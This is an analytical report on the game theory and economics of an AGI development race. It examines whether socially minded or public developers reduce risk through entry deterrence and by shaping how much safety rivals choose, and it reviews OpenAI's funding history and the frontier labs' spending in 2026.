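A public laboratory therefore slows the race only if it would be fairly content for its rival to win. If a for-profit success would be worthless to society, the public laboratory races as hard as a second for-profit one would. If that success would be harmful, the laboratory races harder. The funders most worried about for-profit AGI thus have the strongest reason to speed up the race, which could itself be dangerous if developers sacrifice safety for speed. Unlike Gans's developer, the public laboratory in this model doesn't have to break even, so it can act on its fears even if sales wouldn't pay for the research.

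### Keeping followers out

Suppose the socially minded developer develops AGI first. A for-profit firm can still pay the development cost and enter with an unrestricted product. It must first predict the safe product's price after entry, which may be very different from today's price. If it expects the socially minded developer to give the safe product away, it expects to earn 1, so it stays out if the development cost is above 1.

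In that case, the developer never has to give anything away. It can keep charging 10 as long as potential entrants believe the price would drop to zero if they entered.

A profit-seeking developer that sold only the safe product couldn't deter as many rivals. Once a rival entered, the developer would charge 2, the price that earns it the most, and the rival would earn at least 2.25. So when development costs between 1 and 2.25, the rival stays out only because the developer is socially minded. But a developer that still owes money to lenders may have to charge 2 as well, whatever its motive, and a rival could probably work this out. A developer funded by donations can therefore deter entry better than one that borrowed most of what it needed to win the race.

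Gans thinks the entrant will more likely than not earn enough to cover its costs. If so, the socially minded developer has no reason to race, because half of users end up with the unrestricted product, and the harm is the same, whoever arrives first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* explains that developers race whenever leading is better for them than following, even if they expect to lose by it. The for-profit developer still has much to gain from leading, since it earns 11 if it leads and at most 1, before its costs, if it follows.

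Gans allows that a socially minded winner might delay harmful AGI, but buying a delay this way would be expensive. Suppose AGI products sell for ten years, and a follower needs two years and a development cost of 0.5 to catch up. The socially minded winner earns 2 while it has no rival, then gives its product away. As a follower, the for-profit developer would earn 0.8 over the remaining eight years, for a profit of 0.3, so it would bid up to 10.7 to be first. Donors would have to contribute more than 8.7 to beat it. That would keep half of users off the unrestricted product for two years out of ten. The cost is 87 for every ten years of use prevented, compared with about 2 when being first keeps rivals out for good. Delay could still be worth buying if the first two years were by far the most dangerous, or if governments used them to prepare.

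### Threatening to price below cost

When a follower's development cost is below 1, a free safe product won't keep it out, and the developer has to threaten to pay people to use the safe product. As the previous section showed, the entrant earns (4 + p)²/16 when the safe product's price is p. It stays out if this is less than its development cost, K, which requires

p < 4√K − 4

| Follower's development cost | Price the safe product must fall below | Loss per potential user at that price |
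|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −1.17 | 0.76 |
| 0.25 | −2 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | −2.74 | 2.3 |
| 0.01 | −3.6 | 3.42 |

If a threat works, the rival never enters and the developer never has to pay to carry it out. But the rival will enter if it thinks the developer is bluffing. Economists call a threat credible if the party making it will still want to carry it out, or will have no choice, when the time comes.

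A profit-maximising developer couldn't credibly threaten to pay users 2 each if a rival entered, because it would then lose 1.5 by paying them but earn 0.5 by charging them 2. Funders who care about harm might pay, because their best payment after entry is (h − 4)/2, which is at least 2 once h reaches 8. A rival with a development cost of 0.25 should stay out if it knows that these funders think the harm is greater than 8 and that they have the money.

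However, the funders have less reason to carry out the threat once the entrant has spent its development cost. The entrant then has no reason to leave at any safe price above −4. The prospect of paying users 2 each would have kept unrestricted AGI off the market before entry, but afterwards the same payment only cuts unrestricted use from half of users to a quarter. If the harm is 6 per use, the funders would then pay only 1 per safe user, and the entrant would earn 0.56, more than twice its development cost. The entrant can foresee this, so it enters. The funders would also have to keep paying for as long as the rival stayed in business, and a rival might reasonably expect them to stop.

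If people can take the payment and still buy the unrestricted product, the threat is useless, and only a development cost above 1 will keep the entrant out.

A firm can make a threat more believable by doing something irreversible before any rival arrives. *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (Dixit, 1979) analyses how an established firm's earlier decisions shape what a potential entrant expects. A firm that has already built a large factory, for example, has less reason to cut production when a competitor appears. A socially minded developer could build spare data centres, so that serving more users at a low price would cost it little extra.

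Its funders could also put 1.5 per potential user into a trust that had to subsidise the safe product if an unrestricted rival appeared. If no rival came, they would lose only the use of the money in the meantime. The trust would have to be irrevocable, because funders who put the harm at 6 would want to revoke it once a rival entered. Competition law might also be an obstacle, since many countries restrict dominant firms' use of below-cost pricing to exclude rivals.

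Filling the market with products can also discourage entry, but the firm may have reason to withdraw a product once a competitor sells it too. Suppose a firm sells both tea and coffee to keep competitors out, and a competitor starts selling coffee anyway. The price of coffee falls, which draws customers away from tea. The first firm may then do better by dropping coffee to protect its profits on tea, and a competitor that expects this will enter. Judd (1985), in *Credible Spatial Preemption*, found that a monopoly is less likely to last when the products are close substitutes, when withdrawing one costs little and when sellers of the same product compete fiercely.

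Gans's for-profit developer is in this position, because it drops its own safe product when a safe rival arrives. Selling a full range therefore doesn't protect it from a socially minded follower. A socially minded leader might try a harsher version of the same strategy by threatening to release a free unrestricted product if anyone else enters. The entrant would earn nothing, so even a tiny development cost would deter it. But if the leader carried out the threat, every user, rather than half of them, would have an unrestricted product. The entrant would know that no developer that wanted to minimise harm would do that.

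These threats become more complicated if either side might leave the market. *The Effect of Exit on Entry Deterrence*, a working paper from the US Federal Trade Commission, considers firms with fixed running costs that they can avoid by closing. Some methods of deterrence then stop working, while others work better. In the example, if the overheads of running an AGI service were more than 1, a free safe product would drive out even an entrant that had already paid to develop AGI. But the socially minded developer would also have overheads, and no revenue from a free product, so the entrant might wait for the funders' money to run out.

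### What would decide the case

Whether deterrence works depends first on how much AGI costs the second developer. Followers often pay less than pioneers because they know the product can be built and can hire people who have built it. If one developer's success cut the cost for everyone else from 2 to 0.5, a socially minded developer that arrived first would bring in the rival it was trying to keep out. Secrecy of the kind Sutskever proposed in 2016 and protection against theft would therefore matter as much as price.

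Market size also matters, because a larger market spreads the same development cost over more people. A cost of 2 per potential user in a market of 100 million people falls to 0.5 in a market of 400 million, and entry becomes worthwhile. Compass Lexecon's *Preemptive Entry and Technology Diffusion* (2026) describes research by Shilong Sun and co-authors on American drive-in theatres between 1945 and 1957. Owners were most likely to enter early to block competitors in middle-sized markets, where early entry could credibly deter rivals. AGI would presumably have an enormous market, so only an enormous development cost would keep followers away.

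A lasting lead in quality would help the first developer preempt a follower. If its safe product stayed better by 2 for every user and was free, the follower would earn 0.25 instead of the 1 it would earn at equal quality. With a lead of 4, the follower would earn nothing. But the follower may develop the better product. Dutta, Lach and Rustichini describe markets in which one firm enters early with a low-quality product while another keeps working, launches something better and makes more money. If the follower's AGI were better by 2, the follower would earn 2.25 against a free safe product, so some development costs that would deter it at equal quality no longer would.

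The market for today's models gives little support to those who expect the first AGI to be decisive, many of whom think it would speed up its owner's research and so widen the lead. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that no single winner will take the market for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots, because the models have become commodities. It also argues that the US government deliberately maintains several suppliers so that none comes close to a monopoly. AGI might behave differently from current models, but a government with that policy would have reason to oppose a developer that planned to be the only supplier.

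A socially minded developer can also try to make the unrestricted product less attractive. It might offer vetted security researchers or doctors a version with fewer restrictions, if it could do so safely. *A note on credible spatial preemption in an entry–exit game* (Murooka, 2013) gives some support to this strategy. It shows that an incumbent with shops in enough places can credibly deter entry in a circular city, even though it could close some of them when a competitor arrived. In the example, suppose special versions halve the extra value of the unrestricted product, so that it ranges from 0 to 2. A follower facing free safe products then earns 0.5 instead of 1. If a for-profit developer could offer the same versions, it would earn 10.5 alone, so donors would need only a little over 0.5 to win the race. How much users will pay to avoid restrictions determines both how hard it is to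 win the race and how hard it is to keep followers out.

Finally, the developer has to deter every rival, because one entrant is enough to bring unrestricted AGI to market. Vickers examines a monopolist facing N separate patents, any one of which would let a challenger in. Buying them all is worthwhile only if V − V_I > N × V_C. In a standard model where two firms compete by choosing how much to produce, this condition holds if there is one such patent but fails if there are two.

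With more potential entrants, it becomes more likely that at least one has a low development cost. If each has an independent 20% chance of a cost below 1, the chance that at least one does is 67% with five rivals and 89% with ten. More entrants don't raise what each could earn in the worked example. Two firms that both sold unrestricted AGI would compete its price down to zero, so each would enter only if it expected to be alone. Some rivals may not be firms. The prospect of poor sales wouldn't deter a government that wanted AGI for its armed forces, however cheap the safe product was.

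## What another entrant does to speed and safety

Gans assumes that safety is cheap, so in his model hurrying to be first costs money but doesn't make the resulting AGI more dangerous. Many people who worry about AGI think the main danger is a developer that skips safety work to win. If they are right, a socially minded developer that joins the race changes how careful the other developers are, even if it loses.

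### Cutting corners to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this trade-off. Each team starts with a capability x and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its performance is x − s. The team with the highest performance builds the first AI, which works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The model also includes "enmity", which is how much a team minds losing to a rival. This description comes from *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), which later revised the model.

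A race between two teams that know each other's capability shows what enmity does. Suppose each team values its own safe success at 1, the other's safe success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, and a disaster at 0. The leader's capability is higher by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Overtaking is then worth s − Δ to the follower, while losing is worth s(1 − e). The follower would rather lose as long as

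s ≤ Δ/e

so Δ/e is the most safety the leader can afford without giving up its lead. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader's AI has only a 30% chance of being safe. If enmity falls to 0.5, the chance rises to 60%. At 0.3 or below, the leader can take every precaution.

The pressure on the leader depends on the follower's enmity, or how much it objects to another developer building safe AGI first. A socially minded follower that would be happy with safe AGI from anyone has an enmity of 0 and puts no pressure on the leader. OpenAI's Charter commits the company to behave roughly like this, by promising to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI. A follower that can't accept Google building AGI first has high enmity, and the leader has to cut corners on safety to stay ahead of it.

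A socially minded leader can also make the outcome safer by letting the follower win, which a for-profit leader wouldn't want to do. Suppose enmity is 1 and the leader commits to full safety. The follower then has to make up a gap of only 0.3, so it can win with a safety level just under 0.7. The chance of disaster is about 30%, compared with 70% when the leader competes to stay ahead.

Extra teams usually narrow the leader's margin, so an entrant can raise the danger by being close behind, even if it never wins. *Racing to the precipice* found that more teams and more enmity can both increase the danger, especially if taking risks counts for more than skill. Suppose enmity is 1 and capabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so that the least capable team could match the most capable one by dropping all its precautions. With n teams, the average lead is 1/(n + 1). The average chance of disaster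 is 1 minus that lead, which is 67% with two teams, 75% with three and 83% with five.

Armstrong and his co-authors also found, surprisingly, that teams take more risks when they know more about one another's capabilities. Emery and colleagues traced this to an assumption that the slightest advantage guarantees victory. When they allowed for luck, they found that revealing capabilities makes teams compete less if they are far apart and harder if they are close. The second effect outweighs the first only when small leads are highly decisive. In less decisive races, openness about capabilities makes everyone safer, which helps a socially minded developer that wants to be honest about its progress.

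Emery and colleagues changed another assumption by letting the losers' systems do damage too. A careful loser then contributes directly to safety, but the race becomes more dangerous overall as the losers' precautions matter more. Losers tend to be less capable teams that cut more corners, and every team is tempted to rely on the others' precautions. A socially minded developer that fell behind would not cut those corners, but its caution could encourage other teams to rely on it.

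Some experimental evidence supports the idea that trailing developers take risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links players' choices to their position in a short race, their opponent's behaviour and how the first round went. These patterns came from exploratory analyses. The risks in the experiment also fell on the players themselves, so it doesn't test whether people would take such risks with other people's lives.

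### Why firms race for a prize they would rather not exist

In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, each firm divides a limited budget between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and spending on safety makes a catastrophe less likely if that firm wins. When the same total resources are split among more firms, they find that more of the total goes to speed and the first AGI is more dangerous.

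A simple example, with figures invented for this report, follows the same logic. The industry's total resources are 1. If a developer that spends s on safety wins, it causes a catastrophe with probability 1 − 2s, so a winner that had spent half of the industry's resources on safety would pose no risk. Each developer's chance of winning equals its share of all spending on speed. The prize is worth 1, and a catastrophe lowers every developer's payoff by 1, including the losers'.

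A lone developer has nobody to outrun, so it spends enough on safety to remove the risk. When several identical firms divide the resources equally and each chooses its best split, the results are as follows:

| Number of firms | Share of resources spent on speed | Risk of catastrophe | Expected value of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 0.6 |
| 3 | 25% | 50% | 0 |
| 4 | 27% | 64% | −0.27 |
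| 5 | 29% | 71% | −0.43 |

Most of the extra risk comes from splitting resources among the firms. In a race of four, each firm has only a quarter of the resources, so even one that spent everything on safety couldn't make its AGI harmless.

With four or more firms, reaching AGI has negative value for the winner, yet all of them keep racing. A firm that dropped out of the four-firm race would still face a 64% risk of a catastrophe, which counts as a loss of 1, so its expected loss would be 0.64. Staying in reduces that to 0.55, because the firm might win and survive. Dziuda told UChicago Harris that firms would suffer the catastrophe whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win.

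Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call the number of firms at which this change happens the critical market size, which is three in the example. In their model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at the critical size. The example is too simple to show this reversal. When there are few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because each firm can do more safety work alongside its research. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. Funding a new competitor goes against the first part of that advice.

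### What caution does to a rival

The two-firm version of the example shows why rivals should slow down when one firm commits to caution, and how everyone can be better off as a result. Each firm has half the resources, so the share of its budget it spends on speed equals the risk of catastrophe if it wins. Both start by spending 20% on speed.

If one firm commits to spending only 10% on speed, its rival can spend more on safety and still have a good chance of winning, so the rival cuts its own spending on speed to 15.5%. The overall risk of catastrophe falls from 20% to 13.3%. The rival's expected payoff rises from 0.20 to 0.38. The cautious firm wins less often, but its expected payoff still rises slightly, from 0.20 to 0.22, because a catastrophe is less likely.

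The rival has to believe the promise. Once the rival has slowed to 15.5%, a for-profit firm that had promised 10% would do best by secretly spending about 18% on speed. A developer that wanted only to minimise the risk of catastrophe would not be tempted to do this, and would choose about 6%. Rivals could believe its promise if they knew its motives and expected them to last.

The example exaggerates how much a rival would slow down, because developers in it gain nothing from reaching AGI sooner except a better chance of beating someone else. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by the economist Li Gan, who is unconnected to the Gans model, presents a larger model that includes the value of arriving earlier. In it, three companies each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Arriving earlier improves a company's chance of winning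 a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three.

Gan chose his numbers to match a scenario in which the three companies each spend half their computing power on this research and face a 75% risk of catastrophe. If one company cuts its research almost to nothing, the other two reduce theirs from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the risk falls to 57%. A rule that imposed the same cut on all three would lower the risk to 6%, so one company's restraint achieves about 27% of the reduction that the rule would. These figures depend on an assumed scenario, but they suggest that a cautious developer acting alone can reduce the risk somewhat, though much less than a common rule could.

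A company that slows down slightly may cause its rivals to speed up. In Gan's model with N companies, rivals slow down too if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the value that each company keeps without winning it, and speed up if the prize is smaller. With two companies, any prize is large enough for rivals to slow down. With three, the prize has to be more than three times that value, and with four, more than eight times. Cautious leadership should therefore work best in a race with few competitors.

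A socially minded developer might instead try to make everyone's AI safer by sharing its safety research. In Gan's model, rivals offset part of that benefit by speeding up. Making safety research 25% more productive at every company would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if the companies kept the same speed. But because they know they are safer, they raise the share of computing power they use for research from 50% to 61%, and the risk falls only to 66%.

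If every company published all of its capability research at once, none could get ahead, and Gan finds that they would slow down as much as under a common rule. A socially minded company that published alone wouldn't achieve this, because its rivals would learn from its work and still keep their own discoveries private.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms respond to each other throughout the race, whereas firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model choose only once. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and the risk of disaster begins when the leading firm's AI gets ahead of that knowledge. Each firm can race, slow down or pause at any time. The firms race when the risk is low. When it is high, they keep pace with safety knowledge because neither wants to lose its future profits. At intermediate levels, both behaviours are equilibria, so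 whether the firms race can depend on what each expects of the other.

Keeping pace with safety progress is at least as good for both firms as racing when the annual risk of disaster, suitably averaged, is at least (1 − g)a. Here a is the rate at which profits would grow if both raced, and g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed. If profits would grow by 20% a year and safety knowledge can advance at half of top speed, the threshold is a 10% annual risk. Fudenberg and Koh add that cooperation would be easier if firms also cared about other people's losses, as a socially minded developer does. It becomes harder when firms can hide their progress before releasing a product, because a firm that breaks its word can build a larger lead before anyone notices.

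### Adding a developer or replacing one

Whether a cautious developer competes alongside the for-profit developers or replaces one of them matters more than the size of its budget. In the table below, the cautious developer always spends a tenth of its budget on speed.

| Developers in the race | Risk if the cautious developer wins | Risk if a for-profit developer wins | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
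| One for-profit | n/a | 0% | 0% |
| Two for-profit | n/a | 20% | 20% |
| One for-profit, one cautious | 10% | 15.5% | 13.3% |
| Two for-profit, one cautious with new resources | 10% | 22% | 19.8% |
| Two for-profit, one cautious, sharing the original resources | 40% | 48% | 46.5% |

Replacing one of two for-profit firms with a cautious developer cuts the risk by a third, but adding the same developer as a third competitor barely changes it, even though this increases the industry's resources by half. The for-profit firms still compete with each other and now also with the newcomer, so they spend slightly more on speed. The chance that the cautious newcomer wins roughly offsets the added risk. The newcomer would raise the overall risk if it spent more than about 11% of its budget on speed.

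Adding a developer does much more damage if it hires researchers and buys chips that the other firms would have used. Each developer then has only a third of the original resources and can't do enough safety work, so the risk more than doubles. This result assumes that safety depends on how much the winner spends on it rather than on the fraction of its budget. Splitting up the researchers would matter less if safety research at one company also protected everyone else's AI.

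In the first row of the example, a lone for-profit developer has no reason to hurry, so even a cautious entrant makes matters worse. This is a warning for anyone entering a market with only one serious developer, as OpenAI's founders thought they were doing in 2015. A real company might hurry anyway, to please its investors or because it expects competitors later. If another for-profit firm would soon have entered, it is fairer to compare the second and third rows, and in that comparison the cautious developer helps. A funder judging an entrant's effect therefore needs to know who would have joined the race without it.

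UChicago Harris says cautious public entry helps partly by providing a safer route to AGI and partly by encouraging private competitors to be more careful. In the example, this encouragement is strong when the cautious developer replaces a for-profit one, but weak or absent when it joins several. With three for-profit firms and a catastrophe ten times as costly, adding an extremely cautious developer slows the firms by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

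### When the size of the catastrophe stops mattering

A natural hope is that a bad enough catastrophe would frighten developers into waiting. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the finance researcher David Tan, argues that it wouldn't. Two developers are each able to deploy AGI, and the winner takes the whole prize. Let V be the value of AGI, π the probability that it does what its developer intends, D the cost of a catastrophe to each developer, and I the cost of deploying. The developer that leads expects

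πV − (1 − π)D − I

and the one that follows expects

−(1 − π)D

The cost of catastrophe, D, appears in both expressions, so it cancels out when a developer compares them. Leading is better whenever V exceeds I/π, however large D is.

Suppose π is 80%, I is 10 and D is 100. Each developer will deploy once AGI is worth more than 12.5. If it is worth 25, the leader expects to lose 10, but the follower expects to lose 20. A developer with no rival would wait until AGI was worth 37.5, when it would expect to break even. Tan calls the range from 12.5 to 37.5 the "suicide region". Someone who counted both developers' losses would wait until AGI was worth 62.5, so even a developer that fully counts its own losses deploys too early.

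The argument assumes that if one developer holds back, the other will immediately deploy an equally dangerous system, so waiting protects nobody. If holding back led the rival to wait too, both would have more time for safety research, and the size of the catastrophe would again affect their decisions. This is why restraint is possible in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Tan contrasts his result with a RAND study in which two states can sustain restraint if misaligned AGI would harm them more than being first would benefit them. He attributes the difference to timing, because RAND's players decide before the race begins and his decide when it is nearly over.

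In Tan's model, a socially minded developer may deploy even sooner than a for-profit one. Tan measures the extra pull of benevolent preemption by a "saviour premium":

D × (π for its own AGI − π for its rival's)

With the numbers above, a developer that thinks its own AGI is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's 75% has a premium of 5, so it will deploy once AGI is worth 6.25 instead of 12.5. If it puts its rival's at 70%, the premium is 10, which covers the cost of deploying, and it will deploy even AGI with no commercial value. The more it fears a catastrophe, the larger the premium becomes. Going first does reduce the risk if its belief is correct and its rival is about to deploy, but two developers can't both be right that they are the safer one.

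Tan would penalize only the developer that deploys unsafe AGI, not its rival. In his model, a penalty of 2D closes the gap because it makes the leader count both developers' losses. In the example, a penalty of 200 would raise the value at which a developer deploys from 12.5 to 62.5. Since nobody could pay after a true catastrophe, Tan proposes that developers deposit the money beforehand and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. He admits that no company or state could put up twice the cost of global ruin, but argues that a smaller sum would still delay deployment and that the full amount is realistic for lesser disasters.

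The proposal may be more affordable than Tan suggests. His formula applies the penalty only if the AGI turns out to be misaligned, which has a 20% chance in the example, but his proposal takes the money from anyone who deploys without a certificate, whether or not the AGI is misaligned. A penalty that is certain to apply needs to be only a fifth as large to have the same effect, so 40 would be enough instead of 200. That is still four times the cost of deploying, and the penalty would be useless if the certifier couldn't tell safe AGI from unsafe AGI.

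Developers could also promise to share the value of AGI with whoever loses the race. If the loser received 40%, neither developer in the example would deploy AGI before it was worth 62.5. A socially minded developer could offer such a share more willingly than a for-profit one, since its funders don't want the profit. The offer would have to be binding, and it would slow the race only if the for-profit developer made a similar promise or believed it was likely to lose.

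### Why Gans and the 2026 model disagree

Gans, like Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, predicts that a for-profit developer will respond aggressively to an aggressive competitor and more gently to a gentle one. In the product example, when the socially minded developer cuts the price of its safe product from 2 to 0, the for-profit developer cuts the price of its unrestricted product from 3 to 2. In the race example, when one firm cuts its spending on speed from 20% to 10%, the other cuts its own to 15.5%. In both examples, the second firm moves about half as far as the first.

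The two models disagree because the socially minded developer has to reduce harm in a different way in each. In Gans's market, it has to charge low prices to take customers away from the unrestricted product. Its rival responds with low prices too and wins many of those customers back. In the race, the socially minded developer reduces harm by being slow and careful, and its rival's response adds to the benefit. Gans's conclusion is therefore hard to avoid if most of the danger comes from how people use AGI, but the 2026 model is a better guide if most of it comes from building AGI in a hurry.

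The two models also differ in how the developer is funded. A cautious developer is less likely to win, so it expects less revenue. In the two-firm race, a firm that cuts its spending on speed from 20% to 10% reduces its expected winnings from 0.40 to 0.35. A public project can accept that shortfall because taxpayers cover it. Gans's developer has to break even, and if its lenders were counting on the full 0.40, it couldn't afford to be so careful. In this example, donors could cover the small difference, but they would also be paying for the research of a developer with only a 39% chance of winning.

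The models also use different comparisons. Gans asks what happens when a socially minded developer joins a market, and the answer would be the same if it were one of several. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues treat the number of competitors as a danger in itself, so a cautious newcomer has to do enough good to offset the danger its arrival adds. Their most encouraging result is that rivals slow down when one firm commits to caution, but that firm is already in the race. A philanthropist who founds another laboratory can't assume that rivals will slow down. The result applies better to one who persuades an existing laboratory to slow down, or buys it and makes it more careful.

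Both kinds of harm could occur in the same world. If a cautious developer slows its only rival and the rival then wins without a catastrophe, the rival can still sell an unrestricted product, which half of the users in the worked example would choose. The cautious developer has then made the arrival of AGI safer without changing what people do with it afterwards. If the cautious developer wins instead, it must keep followers out, and the slower pace that made its AGI safe may have left them close behind.

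## What the race costs and what mission-driven funders can pay

In the worked example, donors had to pay only about a tenth of the cost of winning the race. Whether real funders could afford their share depends on how much it costs to develop AGI. OpenAI's founders raised their estimate several times, and as they did, they turned to investors instead of donors for money.

### How OpenAI outgrew its donors

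OpenAI's backers pledged $1 billion in 2015, but only about 13% of it arrived as donations. TechStory's *Elon Musk's OpenAI funding controversy* cites tax filings showing that the non-profit received $133.2 million between its founding and the end of 2021, most of it before 2019. YC Research, one of the named donors, gave nothing.

In 2017 emails that OpenAI later published, Sutskever explained why AGI had come to look so much more expensive. A large cluster of chips used to let a company run more experiments at once, but it couldn't make any single experiment much faster, so a university laboratory could still compete with Google. Researchers had since learned to combine hundreds of chips on one experiment, which he estimated had made the smallest competitive cluster 10 to 100 times larger.

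He asked for modest sums at first. In July 2017 he wanted to expand OpenAI's cluster from 600 graphics processors to 5,000, which would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run for a year. But he expected hardware spending to grow exponentially, and thought AGI could "ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware".

Donations didn't keep up. Musk suspended his quarterly payments in 2017. OpenAI tried to raise $100 million in 2018 and got just under $50 million, according to TechYes' *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, a copy of live reports from their trial. Greg Brockman, another founder, had told Musk that January that wealthy people showed some appetite for donating but a "very large appetite" for investing.

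OpenAI could probably have survived as a small non-profit. In December 2018 Altman told Musk that OpenAI should have enough money for about two more years, even if it grew aggressively. Musk replied that several hundred million dollars wouldn't be enough to matter against Google, and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". The two men later fought in court over what OpenAI did next, but they agree that the founders became concerned in 2017 that AGI would need more resources than charity could provide. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* quotes Musk's own court filing on this point.

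In 2019, OpenAI created a capped-profit company so that it could take money from investors. Microsoft first invested $1 billion, as much as all the 2015 donors together had pledged. By March 2023, Fortune (2023) put OpenAI's value at about $30 billion. Three years later, OpenAI raised $122 billion in a single round that valued it at $852 billion. That round brought in more than 900 times what the non-profit had received in donations through 2021.

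Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) mentions a further $110 billion in February 2026, but this was almost certainly part of the same round, because the February investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion before their money went in, and adding $122 billion gives exactly $852 billion. In November, unnamed sources reported a first payment of $11 billion towards a new round at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. OpenAI had hoped to raise at least $30 billion in that round but cut its target to $15–20 billion. The Rio Times found no written confirmation from the company (*OpenAI Reportedly Raises US$11 Billion*, 2026).

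### Buying a seat at the table

A philanthropist who can't afford a frontier laboratory might still influence one. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy tried this in March 2017, when it recommended $30 million for OpenAI over three years. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and, with one other member, took on oversight of OpenAI's safety and governance work.

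Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) explains that the case for the grant depended on this partnership rather than on the research the money would pay for. Open Philanthropy thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI was fairly likely to be far more influential than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) and for analysis of future policy problems. Open Philanthropy planned to review the grant by asking whether its involvement had changed anything OpenAI did.

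The race models imply that this approach is better than founding another laboratory, and it cost little by later standards. The $30 million grant was more than a fifth of everything OpenAI's non-profit received through 2021. At the valuation reported in November 2026, the same sum would buy about 0.0025% of the company.

Critics doubted the bargain at the time. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that OpenAI mainly gained a respected safety funder's endorsement, since the money meant little to it. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with Dario Amodei, then an OpenAI researcher, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis now run Anthropic.

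In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, an online discussion, one contributor recalls that Karnofsky encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but adds that it is difficult to show what any board member changed. According to the same discussion, Altman was happy to have Open Philanthropy involved but didn't need its money. If so, the funder had little leverage, since it couldn't threaten much by leaving.

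### What the leading developers spend

The best recent figures cover the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's come from a filing with the US market regulator, reported in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). OpenAI hasn't published accounts, so its figures come from press reports of what it told investors, relayed by Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. Each company's operating costs are roughly its revenue plus its operating loss.

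| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI (unconfirmed) | Anthropic (filing) |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating loss | $10.9 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Operating costs | $20.9 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating costs per month | $7.0 billion | $5.8 billion |

OpenAI's costs here leave out $2.6 billion of share-based pay. Anthropic's much larger net loss for the quarter, $23.3 billion, is mostly an accounting charge. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* explains that some of Anthropic's loans can be converted into shares, so when the company's value rises, accounting rules require it to record a loss even though it has spent nothing.

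Both companies have promised to spend much more. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. Those payments alone average $5.8 billion a month, as much as all its operating costs in the third quarter.

OpenAI's projected spending on computing power has risen quickly. The company told investors in February 2026 to expect about $600 billion by 2030. In July, *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026) reported a higher projection, and *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) described a presentation from the same month that put the figure at $856 billion. ITHome's *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元* reported in November that an analyst at the research firm Bernstein had added up OpenAI's disclosed contracts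 and got $614 billion, a total that assumes no data centre is late or cancelled. The lowest of these figures is more than 60 times what Sutskever thought the hardware for AGI would cost.

Customers should cover much of this. The July presentation projected that OpenAI's cash burn, the amount by which its spending exceeds the money coming in, would total $278 billion. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) cites unnamed sources who expect a burn of $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, while revenue triples to $105 billion.

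Some rivals can also draw on money from other businesses. Meta was trying to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*, and SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI company xAI, had agreed to a $40 billion deal to lease chips and servers. A socially minded developer would have to compete with these companies for hardware.

### What philanthropy could pay

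The largest charity connected to AI is the OpenAI Foundation, the successor to OpenAI's original non-profit. It held shares and rights to shares worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a tax filing described in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It began that year with about $14 million on hand and gave away about $41 million over the year.

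The stake is probably worth more now. The foundation owned about 26% of OpenAI in October 2025, not counting its rights to further shares. If it has bought and sold no shares since, and the new funding rounds reduced every existing owner's share by the same proportion, it now owns about 22%, worth roughly $275 billion at the valuation reported in November. Its planned giving is far smaller. Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI Foundation*, an online reference page, lists a commitment of $1 billion in grants for 2026 and 2027, covering health, economic effects, community programmes and making society more resilient to AI.

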